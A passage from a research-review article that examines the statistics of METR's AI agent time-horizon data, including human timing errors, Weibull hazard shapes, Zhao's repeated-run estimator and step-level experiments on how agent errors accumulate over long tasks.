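Alexander Barry estimated the size of these errors for METR's March note. He compared the times of different baseliners who had completed the same task, and compared experts' estimates with times measured later for the same tasks. On a natural-log scale, the error has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one baseliner's time and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. When METR averages several baseliners' times, the 0.78 is divided by the square root of the number of baseliners.

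Scatter in task lengths can noticeably lower the fitted κ, but it is too small to explain the fitted shapes alone. If every task has the same constant hazard and true lengths scatter around the recorded ones as much as expert estimates do, the ratio of T80 to T50 corresponds to a κ of about 0.8. If they scatter only as much as a single baseliner's time does, κ is about 0.88. Measured times are also more common than estimates in TH1.1, except among the longest tasks.

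Errors in recorded task length also tend to exaggerate the most extreme values, so Barry thinks most of the longest tasks are really shorter than recorded. Agents then appear to do better on very long tasks than they really do, which again flattens the curve. When he capped every task's length at eight hours, the T50 of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

The estimates could be worse than Barry's figure suggests. In an earlier comment, Barry recalled hearing that only about 60% of the estimates came within a factor of three of the baseliners' times. Korenblit, a reader who refitted Jonas Moss's statistical model of METR's data, took this to imply a standard deviation of about 1.25, instead of the 0.8 Korenblit had been using. Barry's comparison also covers only tasks that at least one person completed, and experts may be less accurate about tasks that nobody finished.

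### How much equally long tasks differ

For a constant hazard to produce a κ of 0.7, effective lengths have to vary by a factor of about 3.7. Errors in the human times provide some of this variation. To make up the rest, real risk would need to differ by a factor of about 2.2 among tasks with expert estimates and about 3.3 among tasks that two baseliners timed.

Moss's reanalysis suggests the variation is larger than that. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he measures how far each task's difficulty departs from the average for its length and converts that into an equivalent time, much like effective length. A task whose equivalent time is five times its human time is as hard for AI as a typical task five times as long. In a reply below the post, Moss put the scatter at a factor of 22 for a sizable proportion of tasks.

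Moss defines two 80% horizons (T80), a "typical" one for an average task and a "marginal" one for a random task. They show how this scatter affects the shape. Thomas Kwa of METR compared both with METR's figure for an agent he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Both definitions give the same T50, so the shape can be calculated from each T80. The table assumes a T50 of five hours, close to METR's estimate for that agent.

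| Source of the 80% horizon | T80 | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, average difficulty for its length | 110 minutes | 1.1 |
| METR | 42 minutes | 0.6 |
| Moss, random task | 5 minutes | 0.3 |

The typical horizon comes closest to describing what happens within a task, because it leaves out the differences between tasks. The Weibull shape it implies is close to a constant hazard. The calculation is rough because Moss fitted logistic curves instead of Weibull curves and the T50 comes from METR's fit.

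Kwa replied that METR's figure is lower than the typical horizon for two reasons. First, METR has few baseliner times per task, often two or fewer, so its human times are noisy. Second, tasks that truly take people the same time differ in how hard they are for AI. If METR could account for both, he expected the slopes to become steeper and the 80% horizons longer. He said METR would want to correct only for the noise, because a useful horizon should describe a randomly chosen task. Moss then withdrew his claim that METR's method measures the typical horizon, but he also doubted that it measures the marginal horizon.

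Barry pointed out that errors in the expert estimates inflate Moss's scatter, and Moss accepted that this could explain why his marginal horizons were so short. Nguyen and Fithian also found a more regular pattern than Moss did. In their analysis, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well over the whole range of METR's tasks, but poorly among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes.

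Scatter can come from the tasks themselves or from errors in timing them. The source matters for predicting how often an agent will succeed, but much less for interpreting κ, because both kinds of scatter flatten the overall curve without changing anything that happens during a run.

Moss and Nguyen and Fithian could estimate the scatter only because many agents each attempted the same tasks several times. A success curve averages over these repeated attempts, and Zhao uses them to estimate k.

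## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard for it, every run is a coin flip, and two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half, two runs both succeed 50% of the time. The success curve is the same in both cases because it averages over tasks.

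The *double-success curve* gives the probability that two runs of the same task by the same agent both succeed, as a function of how long the task takes a human. The more often two runs of a task end the same way, the more risk must vary among tasks of the same length. An analyst who knows how much of the slow decline in success comes from this variation can work out how the risk of failure changes during a task.

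### Reading the success curve at a longer length

Zhao turned this idea into a simple rule. In the model of the previous section, a task with frailty Z accumulates a total hazard of Z × (t/s)^k, so a run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs of the task are independent, they both succeed with the square of that probability:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the probability that a single run succeeds on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Because this holds for every value of Z, it also holds for the average over all tasks:

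double success at t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk of failure as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task (k > 1), a single run matches the risk of the two one-hour runs in less than two hours, because its later part is more dangerous. With k = 2, it takes about 1 hour 25 minutes. If the hazard falls (k < 1), it takes more than two hours.

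The table applies the rule to an agent whose success curve follows METR's formula with a slope β of 0.8, a fairly typical value for the leading agents in TH1.1.

| Within-task shape k | Risk within each task | Double success at T50 | Chance of a second success after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 73% |
| 2 | rises | 43% | 86% |

All three rows have the same success curve. Their double-success rates differ by only a few percentage points, so measuring the differences takes many tasks. The rate cannot fall to the 25% of the coin-flip case, because this success curve requires tasks to differ at least a little. As k grows, the double-success rate approaches 50%, the rate when the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half.

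METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough check by hand. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its T50 and had mixed results on another third. If the mixed results were spread evenly from one success in eight runs to seven in eight, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 43% of the time, which matches the bottom row of the table. GPT-5's fitted slope in TH1.0 was 1.11, steeper than 0.8, which would raise k further, to about 2.7.

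### From pairs of runs to an estimate of k

Zhao's estimator uses tasks of all lengths and has two steps. The first fits METR's logistic curve to the share of runs that an agent passed on each task. The second uses pairs of runs on the same task. If an agent passed four of its six runs, both runs succeeded in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, or 40%. Zhao fits a curve to these percentages too, but keeps the slope from the first step and lets the curve move only sideways.

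The distance the double-success curve moves, counted in doublings of human time, estimates 1/k. A distance of exactly one doubling means a constant hazard. A shorter distance means the risk rises within tasks, and a longer one means it falls. For an agent with a T50 of four hours, the curve would cross 50% at two hours with a constant hazard, at 2 hours 50 minutes with k = 2, and at about an hour and a half with k = 0.7.

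This reading of the distance doesn't depend on the Weibull form. Two runs of a task accumulate twice the hazard of one. If the average hazard from the start of a task up to time t never rises as t grows, doubling the task's length at most doubles its total hazard. A single run must therefore be at least twice as long as each of the two runs to match their combined risk, so the distance between the curves is at least one doubling at every length. If the average hazard never falls, the distance is at most one doubling.

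An estimate clearly below one is therefore evidence against a hazard that stays constant or falls throughout a task. It isn't evidence that the hazard rises throughout, because the distance could be above one at some lengths and below one at others.

The argument also depends on METR's logistic formula being right for the success curve. When Zhao replaced that formula with a curve that could take any falling shape, every interval included 1 and the results gave little information. The conclusion therefore comes partly from the formula, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the formula isn't exactly right. But for the strongest agents, which matter most here, their curves nearly match it.

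### What METR's runs show

Zhao estimated 1/k for each agent that METR had run at least twice on each of 60 or more tasks, which included 20 agents in TH1.1 and 33 in TH1.0. Zhao computed the 95% intervals by resampling whole task families 1,000 times, which is stricter than Hamilton's resampling of single results or tasks. The two releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

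None of the intervals lay entirely above one. Zhao repeated the analysis with different task selections and weights, producing more than 600 intervals, and none of those did either. So the data gave no sign that the risk falls within tasks.

Failing to detect falling risk doesn't prove that it is absent, since many of the intervals include the value one. For some agents, the model also couldn't show falling risk, because the within-task shape k can't be lower than the slope β, and their β was above one. This was the case for 15 of the 32 TH1.0 agents with usable results, but only one agent in 20 in TH1.1.

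The upper ends of the intervals are more informative because they limit how fast the risk could be falling. If the fitted shape of about 0.7 described the risk within tasks, as Hamilton and Ord assumed of their own estimates, 1/k would be 1.43. Zhao defines the leading agents as those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes, and all their intervals in the main analysis end below 1.1. Under Zhao's assumptions, the risk is therefore unlikely to fall as fast for any of these agents as it would with a shape of 0.7.

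Risk appears to rise for some leading agents. Zhao prefers evidence from pairs of runs that METR started in separate batches, because runs started together may share a fault. In TH1.0, all five leading agents had intervals for 1/k entirely below one on these pairs. In TH1.1, only five of the ten leading agents had enough such pairs, and three of those five had intervals below one. The table gives the estimates of 1/k from separate batches for three agents.

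| Agent | 1/k in TH1.0 (95% interval) | 1/k in TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

The estimate for GPT-5 in TH1.1 corresponds to a k of about 2.2. For Opus 4.6, k is about 1.8, but the interval runs from just below 1 to about 3.6, so a constant hazard remains possible. In simulations, Zhao's intervals contained the true value between 88% and 95% of the time, so they may be slightly too narrow. Zhao also did not correct for testing many agents.

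### The result that changes with the choice of tasks

The evidence for rising risk holds under many changes to the analysis. In TH1.1, nine of the ten leading agents have intervals below one when Zhao uses all pairs of runs. Excluding the single-step tasks leaves the count at nine, but weighting every task equally lowers it to six.

It drops to zero when Zhao keeps only the tasks that baseliners timed, excluding those whose length an expert estimated. In TH1.0, the same restriction leaves three of five.

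Part of the reason may be that fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also change. The median 1/k across all eligible agents in TH1.1 is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only baseline-timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose times were estimated. These medians cover somewhat different sets of agents, because only 13 agents had enough tasks with estimated times.

Oddly, the combined tasks give a lower figure than either group alone. Combining the groups may create part of the apparent rise. Estimates are more common among the longest tasks in TH1.1, so if tasks with estimated times are also riskier per hour, longer tasks will be riskier per hour on average, even if the risk doesn't rise within any task. Zhao lists the changing mix of tasks and errors in human times as possible explanations but couldn't establish either. Until someone does, the TH1.1 result is weak evidence of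 rising risk.

The TH1.0 result is steadier, but it rests on five agents that attempted the same tasks. If the logistic formula holds, the success curve alone already suggested rising risk for o3 and GPT-5, so the repeated runs add the most information about o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Zhao's paper is also a preprint by a single author. Zhao says that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematics, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and that DeepSeek and OpenAI's Codex helped with review. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The shift rule takes only a few lines to verify, but the estimates depend on many choices in the code. The code is public, but no reply or independent rerun appears to have been posted as a preprint so far.

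### Other evidence from the same runs

Nguyen and Fithian instead measured agreement between runs by counting the sets in which every run passed or every run failed. These made up 83% of all sets, compared with an expected share of about 60%. The expected share is already high because any agent passes nearly all its runs on very easy tasks and fails nearly all on very hard ones.

They attribute the extra agreement partly to differences in difficulty between equally long tasks and partly to the match between a particular agent and a particular task. An agent might use one programming library well and another badly, which a single ability score can't capture. Their fullest model therefore includes a correlation between runs, with the same value for all agents. Extra runs of one task then count for less in the fit because they mostly repeat the information from earlier runs.

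The 83% figure indicates that equally long tasks differ a lot in difficulty for a given agent, unless the runs agree for some other reason. It doesn't show whether the risk of failure rises or falls. To estimate k, an analyst also has to relate the amount of agreement to how slowly success declines with task length.

The two models also differ in how agreement between runs varies with task length. In Zhao's model, two runs should agree more closely on long tasks than on short ones. With a constant hazard and a slope of 0.8, their correlation would be about 0.26 on very short tasks, 0.46 at T50 and close to 0.57 on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian's correlation is the same at every length, but it applies after their model accounts for each task's difficulty, so the two correlations can't be compared directly.

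Zhao also tested the model on triples of runs. The model predicts how often all three runs succeed, which gives a second estimate of k. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 agents in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0, more often than the one in 20 expected by chance, so the model fits some agents poorly. But among the leading agents, the estimates conflicted in only one of 15 results.

Merlet Echavarría (2026), in the preprint *The reliability gap*, fitted curves to the probability that four runs all succeed. According to Zhao, the four-run horizon, the human task time at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs, was on average 2.33 times shorter than T50 in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. At the TH1.0 ratio, an agent with a T50 of four hours would have a four-run horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes.

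In Zhao's model, this ratio equals 4^(1/k). The four-run horizon would be a quarter of T50 under a constant hazard and about a seventh of T50 if k were 0.7. The observed ratios imply a k of about 1.6 (1/k of 0.61 to 0.63). This is close to Zhao's median for TH1.1, though Merlet Echavarría used the same METR data with a different selection of runs. The preprint interprets the ratio as a gap in reliability and makes no claim about how risk changes within a task.

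### Runs that succeed or fail together

All these estimates of k assume that runs of the same task have independent outcomes. Runs that METR launches together might violate this assumption. If a server failure causes all six runs to fail, the task looks much harder than it is. An agent that makes nearly the same choices every time would also produce similar outcomes across runs.

When two runs share luck, both succeed more often, which lowers the estimate of 1/k and makes risk falsely appear to rise. In one of Zhao's examples, where the true 1/k is 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate to 0.37.

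To check for this problem, Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches, where a gap of an hour between start times separates one batch from the next. If something about a batch affected all its runs, pairs from the same batch would agree more. Averaged over all agents, they didn't, and the estimated extra correlation was −0.04 in TH1.1 and 0.01 in TH1.0, with intervals that included zero.

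But the test could easily miss a moderate correlation. When Zhao simulated an extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time. For the leading agents in TH1.1, a correlation would have to be about 0.26 or more to explain the result by itself, and the data rule that out because the interval ends at 0.07. For the leading agents in TH1.0, the interval extends to 0.82, so the data can't rule out a correlation large enough to explain the result.

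This is why Zhao relies on pairs from different batches for TH1.0. Such pairs remove any luck shared by runs in the same batch, but not a problem that lasts across batches, such as a connection to an agent's tools that stays faulty for weeks.

Careless failures have the opposite effect when they occur at random in single runs. If an agent occasionally submits its answer in the wrong format, regardless of the task, runs of the same task disagree more often and 1/k rises. These random failures can lower the fitted shape κ, but they can't explain why Zhao's estimates of 1/k fall below one.

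### Which tasks METR ran again

A task with only one run has no pairs, so it drops out of the analysis. This doesn't bias the results if METR's reasons for running a task again are unrelated to how hard the task is for the agent. But METR says it often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. Reviewers also check runs for cheating and change some of the scores.

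If the decision to run a task again depends on both its difficulty and its length, the mix of frailties among the remaining tasks varies with length. Zhao worked through two examples with a constant hazard, where the true 1/k is 1. The estimate rose to 1.14 when tasks stayed in the data with a probability equal to the agent's chance of failing them, and to 1.73 when that probability equaled its chance of passing them. Risk falsely appears to fall in both examples, but this is not a general rule, and other patterns of selection could lower the estimate.

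This is a small worry for the main TH1.1 analysis, since each agent has at least 193 of the 228 tasks. It matters more for pairs from separate batches, because a task has such pairs only if METR ran it at different times, and one reason to rerun a task is that something went wrong. Using separate batches protects against shared luck, but makes the result depend more on why METR reran tasks.

Dropping tasks because of their results causes a similar problem. An analyst might remove tasks that every agent or no agent solves, since they seem uninformative. In Zhao's simulations, removing them raised 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, enough to hide much of a true rise in risk.

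### A changing mix and uncertain lengths

The types of task can also change with length. Short tasks in METR's data are often single steps, while the longest include machine-learning research problems. In Zhao's examples with a true 1/k of 0.5, a changing mix of task types could raise the estimate to 0.70 or lower it to 0.32. Leaving out the single-step tasks barely changed the results for the leading agents, so that difference is an unlikely explanation. The difference between timed and estimated tasks is still a possible explanation.

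Errors in the human times are easier to sort out, though their effect depends on how they arise. If recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, they cover a wider range. Any change in success, including the gap between the two curves, then seems to span more doublings of human time. This makes 1/k too large, which hides rising risk rather than creating a false appearance of it. In Zhao's examples, 1/k was 6% to 11% too large.

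The true times could instead be scattered around the recorded ones, as would happen if an expert gave the same typical estimate to a whole group of tasks. Both curves would then flatten by the same amount, and the distance between them wouldn't change.

Zhao tried a correction based on Barry's estimates of the errors. It lowered the median 1/k of the leading agents from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0. If true times scatter around the recorded ones, the correction is too large. The data aren't enough to determine which kind of error is present.

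Uncertainty in the human times also makes every estimate less certain, but Zhao's intervals treat the recorded lengths as exact. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the confidence intervals for METR's horizons became 14% wider. Zhao's intervals may not widen by the same proportion. If they did, the interval for GPT-5.3-Codex in TH1.1, which ends at 0.97 on pairs from separate batches, would extend past one, leaving only two of the five agents with intervals entirely below one.

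### Does a long task behave like a short one continued?

Even if runs are independent and METR chose its repeats fairly, the estimates of k describe the risk within a task only under the prefix assumption, because no task in METR's data appears at more than one length.

Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but longer tasks are riskier per hour, in proportion to their length. An eight-hour task then has twice the hourly risk of an equally frail four-hour task, and four times the total hazard because it also lasts twice as long. Zhao's estimator would give a k of 2, about the value it gives for several leading agents, even though the risk doesn't rise within any task.

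This is quite plausible because METR excluded work that splits trivially into pieces. Its longer tasks therefore probably have more parts that depend on one another, and could be harder from the start.

The estimates are also large enough to give some reason to doubt that they reflect only a build-up of risk. With a k of 2.2, an agent that completes a task 90% of the time would complete an equally frail task twice as long about 60% of the time, and one four times as long only about 10% of the time. A constant hazard would give 81% and 66%. Such a steep drop could come from errors that compound during a run. It could also mean that most tasks are either clearly within an agent's ability or clearly beyond it. In the extreme case where an agent always or never solves each task, Zhao's estimator gives a 1/k of zero, and so an infinite k, even if risk doesn't build up during any run.

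Zhao acknowledges both readings. Without the prefix assumption, a k above one means only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows more than proportionally with the time a human needs to complete it. More runs of METR's current tasks could make the estimates more precise but couldn't show which reading is right.

That would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes cutting a long task into versions that stop at different points and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also insert errors at chosen points to see whether agents recover, which would separate differences between tasks from changes in risk during the work. Some experiments already follow agents step by step, but on simpler tasks than METR's.

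## What happens to error rates when agents are watched step by step?

Step-by-step checks show when a run went wrong, which METR's pass/fail results do not, so researchers can measure the hazard directly. If the steps arrive one at a time, the first 100 steps of a 400-step run are the same as a 100-step run, so the prefix assumption holds by design. Other experiments use the same kind of problem at several lengths, which removes many of the differences between METR's short and long tasks.

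The risk of error per step mostly rises over a run when the work is simple and repetitive, but on realistic coding tasks many of the decisive errors come in the first few steps.

### Errors, failures and repairs

An agent that misspells a file name, reads the error message and corrects the name has made an error without failing the task. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "error" for a problem at one step and "failure" for the final outcome. (This is not the Zhao who estimated k from repeated runs.) The hazard in a survival model includes only errors that the run never recovers from, so it can stay level while the error rate rises.

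A constant chance of repairing errors lowers the hazard but doesn't make it fall over time. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps. At each later step, it has a 20% chance of repairing the error and a 10% chance of making it permanent. The hazard starts at zero, climbs to about 0.6% per step within roughly ten steps, and stays there. If the chance of repair is only 5% per step, the hazard levels off at about 1.3%. For the hazard to fall, the agent would have to make fewer errors, or repair them faster, as the task goes on.

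| What causes the failures | Hazard during the run |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads the task at the start | falls |
| The agent gets better at repairing errors as it learns the task | falls |
| The agent makes independent slips and repairs them at a steady rate | constant after a short rise |
| Earlier errors make new ones more likely | rises, if the first error isn't fatal |
| The growing record of earlier work makes each step harder | rises |

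### Long runs of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked language models to keep a running sum. The model has a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total comes from a mistake in carrying out the steps.

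In one test, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake. If it had gotten 99% of turns right throughout, its share of runs without a mistake would not have dropped below half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

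That fall isn't quite the same as a rising hazard, because a hazard at a given turn is measured only on runs with no earlier error. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so their average at turn 100 includes runs that first went wrong at turn 5.

In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. For these models, the risk of a first error therefore rises because there is more text to read. This decline almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

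In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured hazards directly for three parts of one job. The model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, each with a code and two numbers. For each record, it had to update a counter, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its earlier answers stayed in its context, the text it reads before each new answer. Serval ran the model on 20 ledgers and repeated the runs on a second machine.

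The three parts behaved differently. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout, close to a constant hazard, though the data don't exclude a moderate rise. The risk of misjudging whether a code was a duplicate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterward.

Much of that last rise comes from harder questions. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could turn up only late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it, possibly because it confused the stored codes as their number grew.

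Within a single run, the risk of failure can stay level for one part of the work and rise for another. A long task made of self-contained pieces might have a nearly constant hazard, while one that depends on remembering details from much earlier would become riskier as it goes on. METR's long tasks are probably closer to the second kind.

Larger models had much lower risks. After step 173, the rate of first duplicate errors was about 8 times lower for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 than for the 8-billion one, and 28 times lower for the 32-billion one. The larger two made too few errors for Serval to show whether their risk also rose. Five of the largest model's 20 runs made some error within 25 steps, while six made none in 400. Such a split would produce a falling hazard, but 20 runs is a small sample, and the difference from the 8-billion model isn't statistically significant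 under Serval's strictest correction.

### Errors that breed errors

When Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a clean history, got worse as the number of planted errors increased.

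Self-conditioning can't raise the hazard if the first error ends the run. It matters in tasks that tolerate some errors, as software tasks often do, because the surviving runs accumulate errors.

With reasoning turned on, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text. Their earlier reasoning also disappears from the context between turns, so they work on each turn more independently.

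How a developer manages the context also affects accuracy. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only its most recent turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes while checking.

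Serval shows how an error can persist without causing any new ones. In one test, Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's own earlier answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later step was correct given the value before it, so per-step accuracy would show only one error, even though every later value of the counter was wrong.

When Serval put the correct count before each new record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In a related test, where irrelevant text before each record had caused miscounts, Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Of 15 runs, five never recovered, four recovered and stayed correct until the end, and four recovered but went wrong again. Agents that can run tests or reread saved files can get similar reminders, but only if they do so and the test results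 or files are correct.

### The same problem at different lengths

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models to shift each letter of a string by one place in the alphabet, add long integers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, and varied the length of each task. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct. The models, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not use calculators or run code.

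A constant hazard didn't fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task, because accuracy stayed high on short strings and then dropped too steeply. Of the two-parameter curves that Hou and colleagues tried, the Weibull, which they call a stretched exponential, fitted best on 14. GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed the same steep drop, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length, but it does postpone the drop. With a 13-letter alphabet, GPT-5's success rate fell to 50% at about 167 letters, compared with 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

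The steepness corresponds to a Weibull shape. One measure of it is the difference between the lengths at which a model succeeds 20% and 80% of the time, divided by the length at which it succeeds half the time. This ratio is 2 when the hazard is constant. Hou and colleagues found ratios from 0.61 to 1.55, which correspond to shapes from about 3.1 down to 1.3. Zhao's shape estimates of around 2 for some of METR's leading agents fall in that range, though the tasks have little in common.

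However, the model sees the whole string before it starts, so a long string could be riskier from the first letter instead of becoming riskier along the way. In a further test, Hou and colleagues cut the symbol problems into parts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve each part separately. Its 50% length grew from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Under a constant hazard, splitting the problems would have gained nothing, so length does matter, but the test doesn't show whether the risk is higher from the start or rises along the way.

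In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used tasks that are closer to real work. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, such as eight for finding and buying headphones online. For their benchmark, HORIZON, they lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

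Performance fell sharply as tasks got longer. In the paper's example, an agent that reliably makes a single robot movement fails completely when the task needs three. Independent errors can't explain this drop, since an agent with a 95% success rate on one movement should still complete 86% of three-movement tasks. But a three-movement task also requires a plan, unlike a single movement, so it may be harder from the start.

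The kinds of failure also changed, with errors in planning and memory, such as forgetting a constraint, coming to dominate in longer tasks. If each kind of failure had its own constant hazard, their shares would be the same at every length. The shift suggests that some risks grow with length, either during the run or because longer tasks require more planning. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one failed run can receive several labels and a longer run has more chances to receive them.

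Joining two unrelated tasks allows a sharper test. If an agent completes each task 80% of the time and its risk of failure is steady, it should complete both 64% of the time. A lower rate would mean that the first task makes the second harder, or that tracking two goals adds its own risk. Running the tasks in both orders, and giving the second only after the agent finishes the first, could separate these explanations.

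### When real agents go wrong

In realistic tasks, people have to read the record of each run to find where it failed. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each used with three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked and finalised them.

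In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The agent's last chance to recover, judging by what it went on to do, passed at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at around step 16. Most of the decisive errors came from something the agent wrongly believed or didn't know.

This looks like the early misunderstanding that would produce a falling hazard, but whether the hazard falls depends on which event counts as failure. The 1,794 runs contain a little over 63,000 steps, or about 35 each. If every run had been that long, the hazard of a decisive error would be about 5.7% per step up to step 7 and 2.4% afterwards. A survival model should instead count failure at the point of no return, and that hazard would be nearly constant, at 3.3% per step up to step 12 and 2.9% afterwards. Successful runs are probably shorter than failed ones,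 which would make the figures for later steps too low.

These averages also mix strong and weak agents, and easy and hard tasks, so they could stay nearly constant even if the risk rises during individual runs.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by several families of models on software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis, and marked the first mistakes. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, so counting every first mistake as a failure would considerably overstate the number of failures. The agent never detected the first mistake in 38.5% of runs.

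They also found that after a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. This is consistent with errors causing more errors, but the ratio combines runs of different difficulty. Wrong steps are more common on hard tasks, so a wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors in otherwise identical histories. Their result is better evidence of cause and effect, though on a much simpler task.

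Recovery depended more on the kind of task than on the program that ran the agent. Agents on software tasks often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because messages from the computer exposed the problems. Agents on command-line tasks noticed more of their mistakes but did not recover because the feedback they got was less useful.

### From ledgers to METR's tasks

The controlled experiments leave out much of what METR's agents can do. An agent with a command line would write a short program to keep a running sum, and then neither self-conditioning nor a crowded context would affect the total. METR's tasks also give feedback. The clearest evidence that errors lead to more errors comes from models that act without reasoning first, while most of the strong agents in METR's data reason before they act.

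Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in more realistic settings. They read existing annotations of failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. However, they note that judging individual steps is subjective in these settings. An agent that repeats an early mistake may also just be unable to do the task.

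These experiments also measure risk per step, while METR's curves use human time. An agent might need 5 steps for one ten-minute stretch of human work and 50 for the next. A constant risk per step would then look like a tenfold rise per human minute. Risk per human minute could also appear to fall if an agent takes many steps exploring at first and then finishes the work with a few commands.

The rising risks in the ledger and string experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that agents generally become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but they don't give a value of k for METR's tasks. The annotated coding runs are more relevant. They suggest that errors cluster early and that some agents then recover, a pattern that a single Weibull curve would describe poorly.

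The statistical tools for studying such runs already exist. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a hazard model with a separate term for each step:

ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α_t + Xβ

Here α_t lets the risk vary freely over time, X records the model and the experimental conditions, and β measures their effects. The event in that study is an agent's decision to end an episode with a claim, not a fatal error. The same statistical model could instead use the point of no return as the event, with extra terms for differences between tasks.

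Working out when that point came in METR's runs would take a lot of human labour. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best succeeded on 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. A small model they trained for this did better. Zhao and colleagues have published their annotated runs, with up to 21 combinations of model and program for each of 89 tasks. Researchers could use these runs to compare the risk early and late in a run while allowing for each task's difficulty, but they would still have to use step numbers in place of human time.

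## What would a falling risk imply for very long tasks?

Falling risk would make agents more useful for long projects. They would sometimes complete tasks many times longer than their T50, and a run that had already lasted a long time would be more likely to finish, which would be a good reason not to replace the agent partway through. But a fitted Weibull shape parameter below one can also come from tasks that differ in risk, even if the risk within each task is constant or rising, and in that case some of these expectations would be wrong.

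### Success far beyond T50

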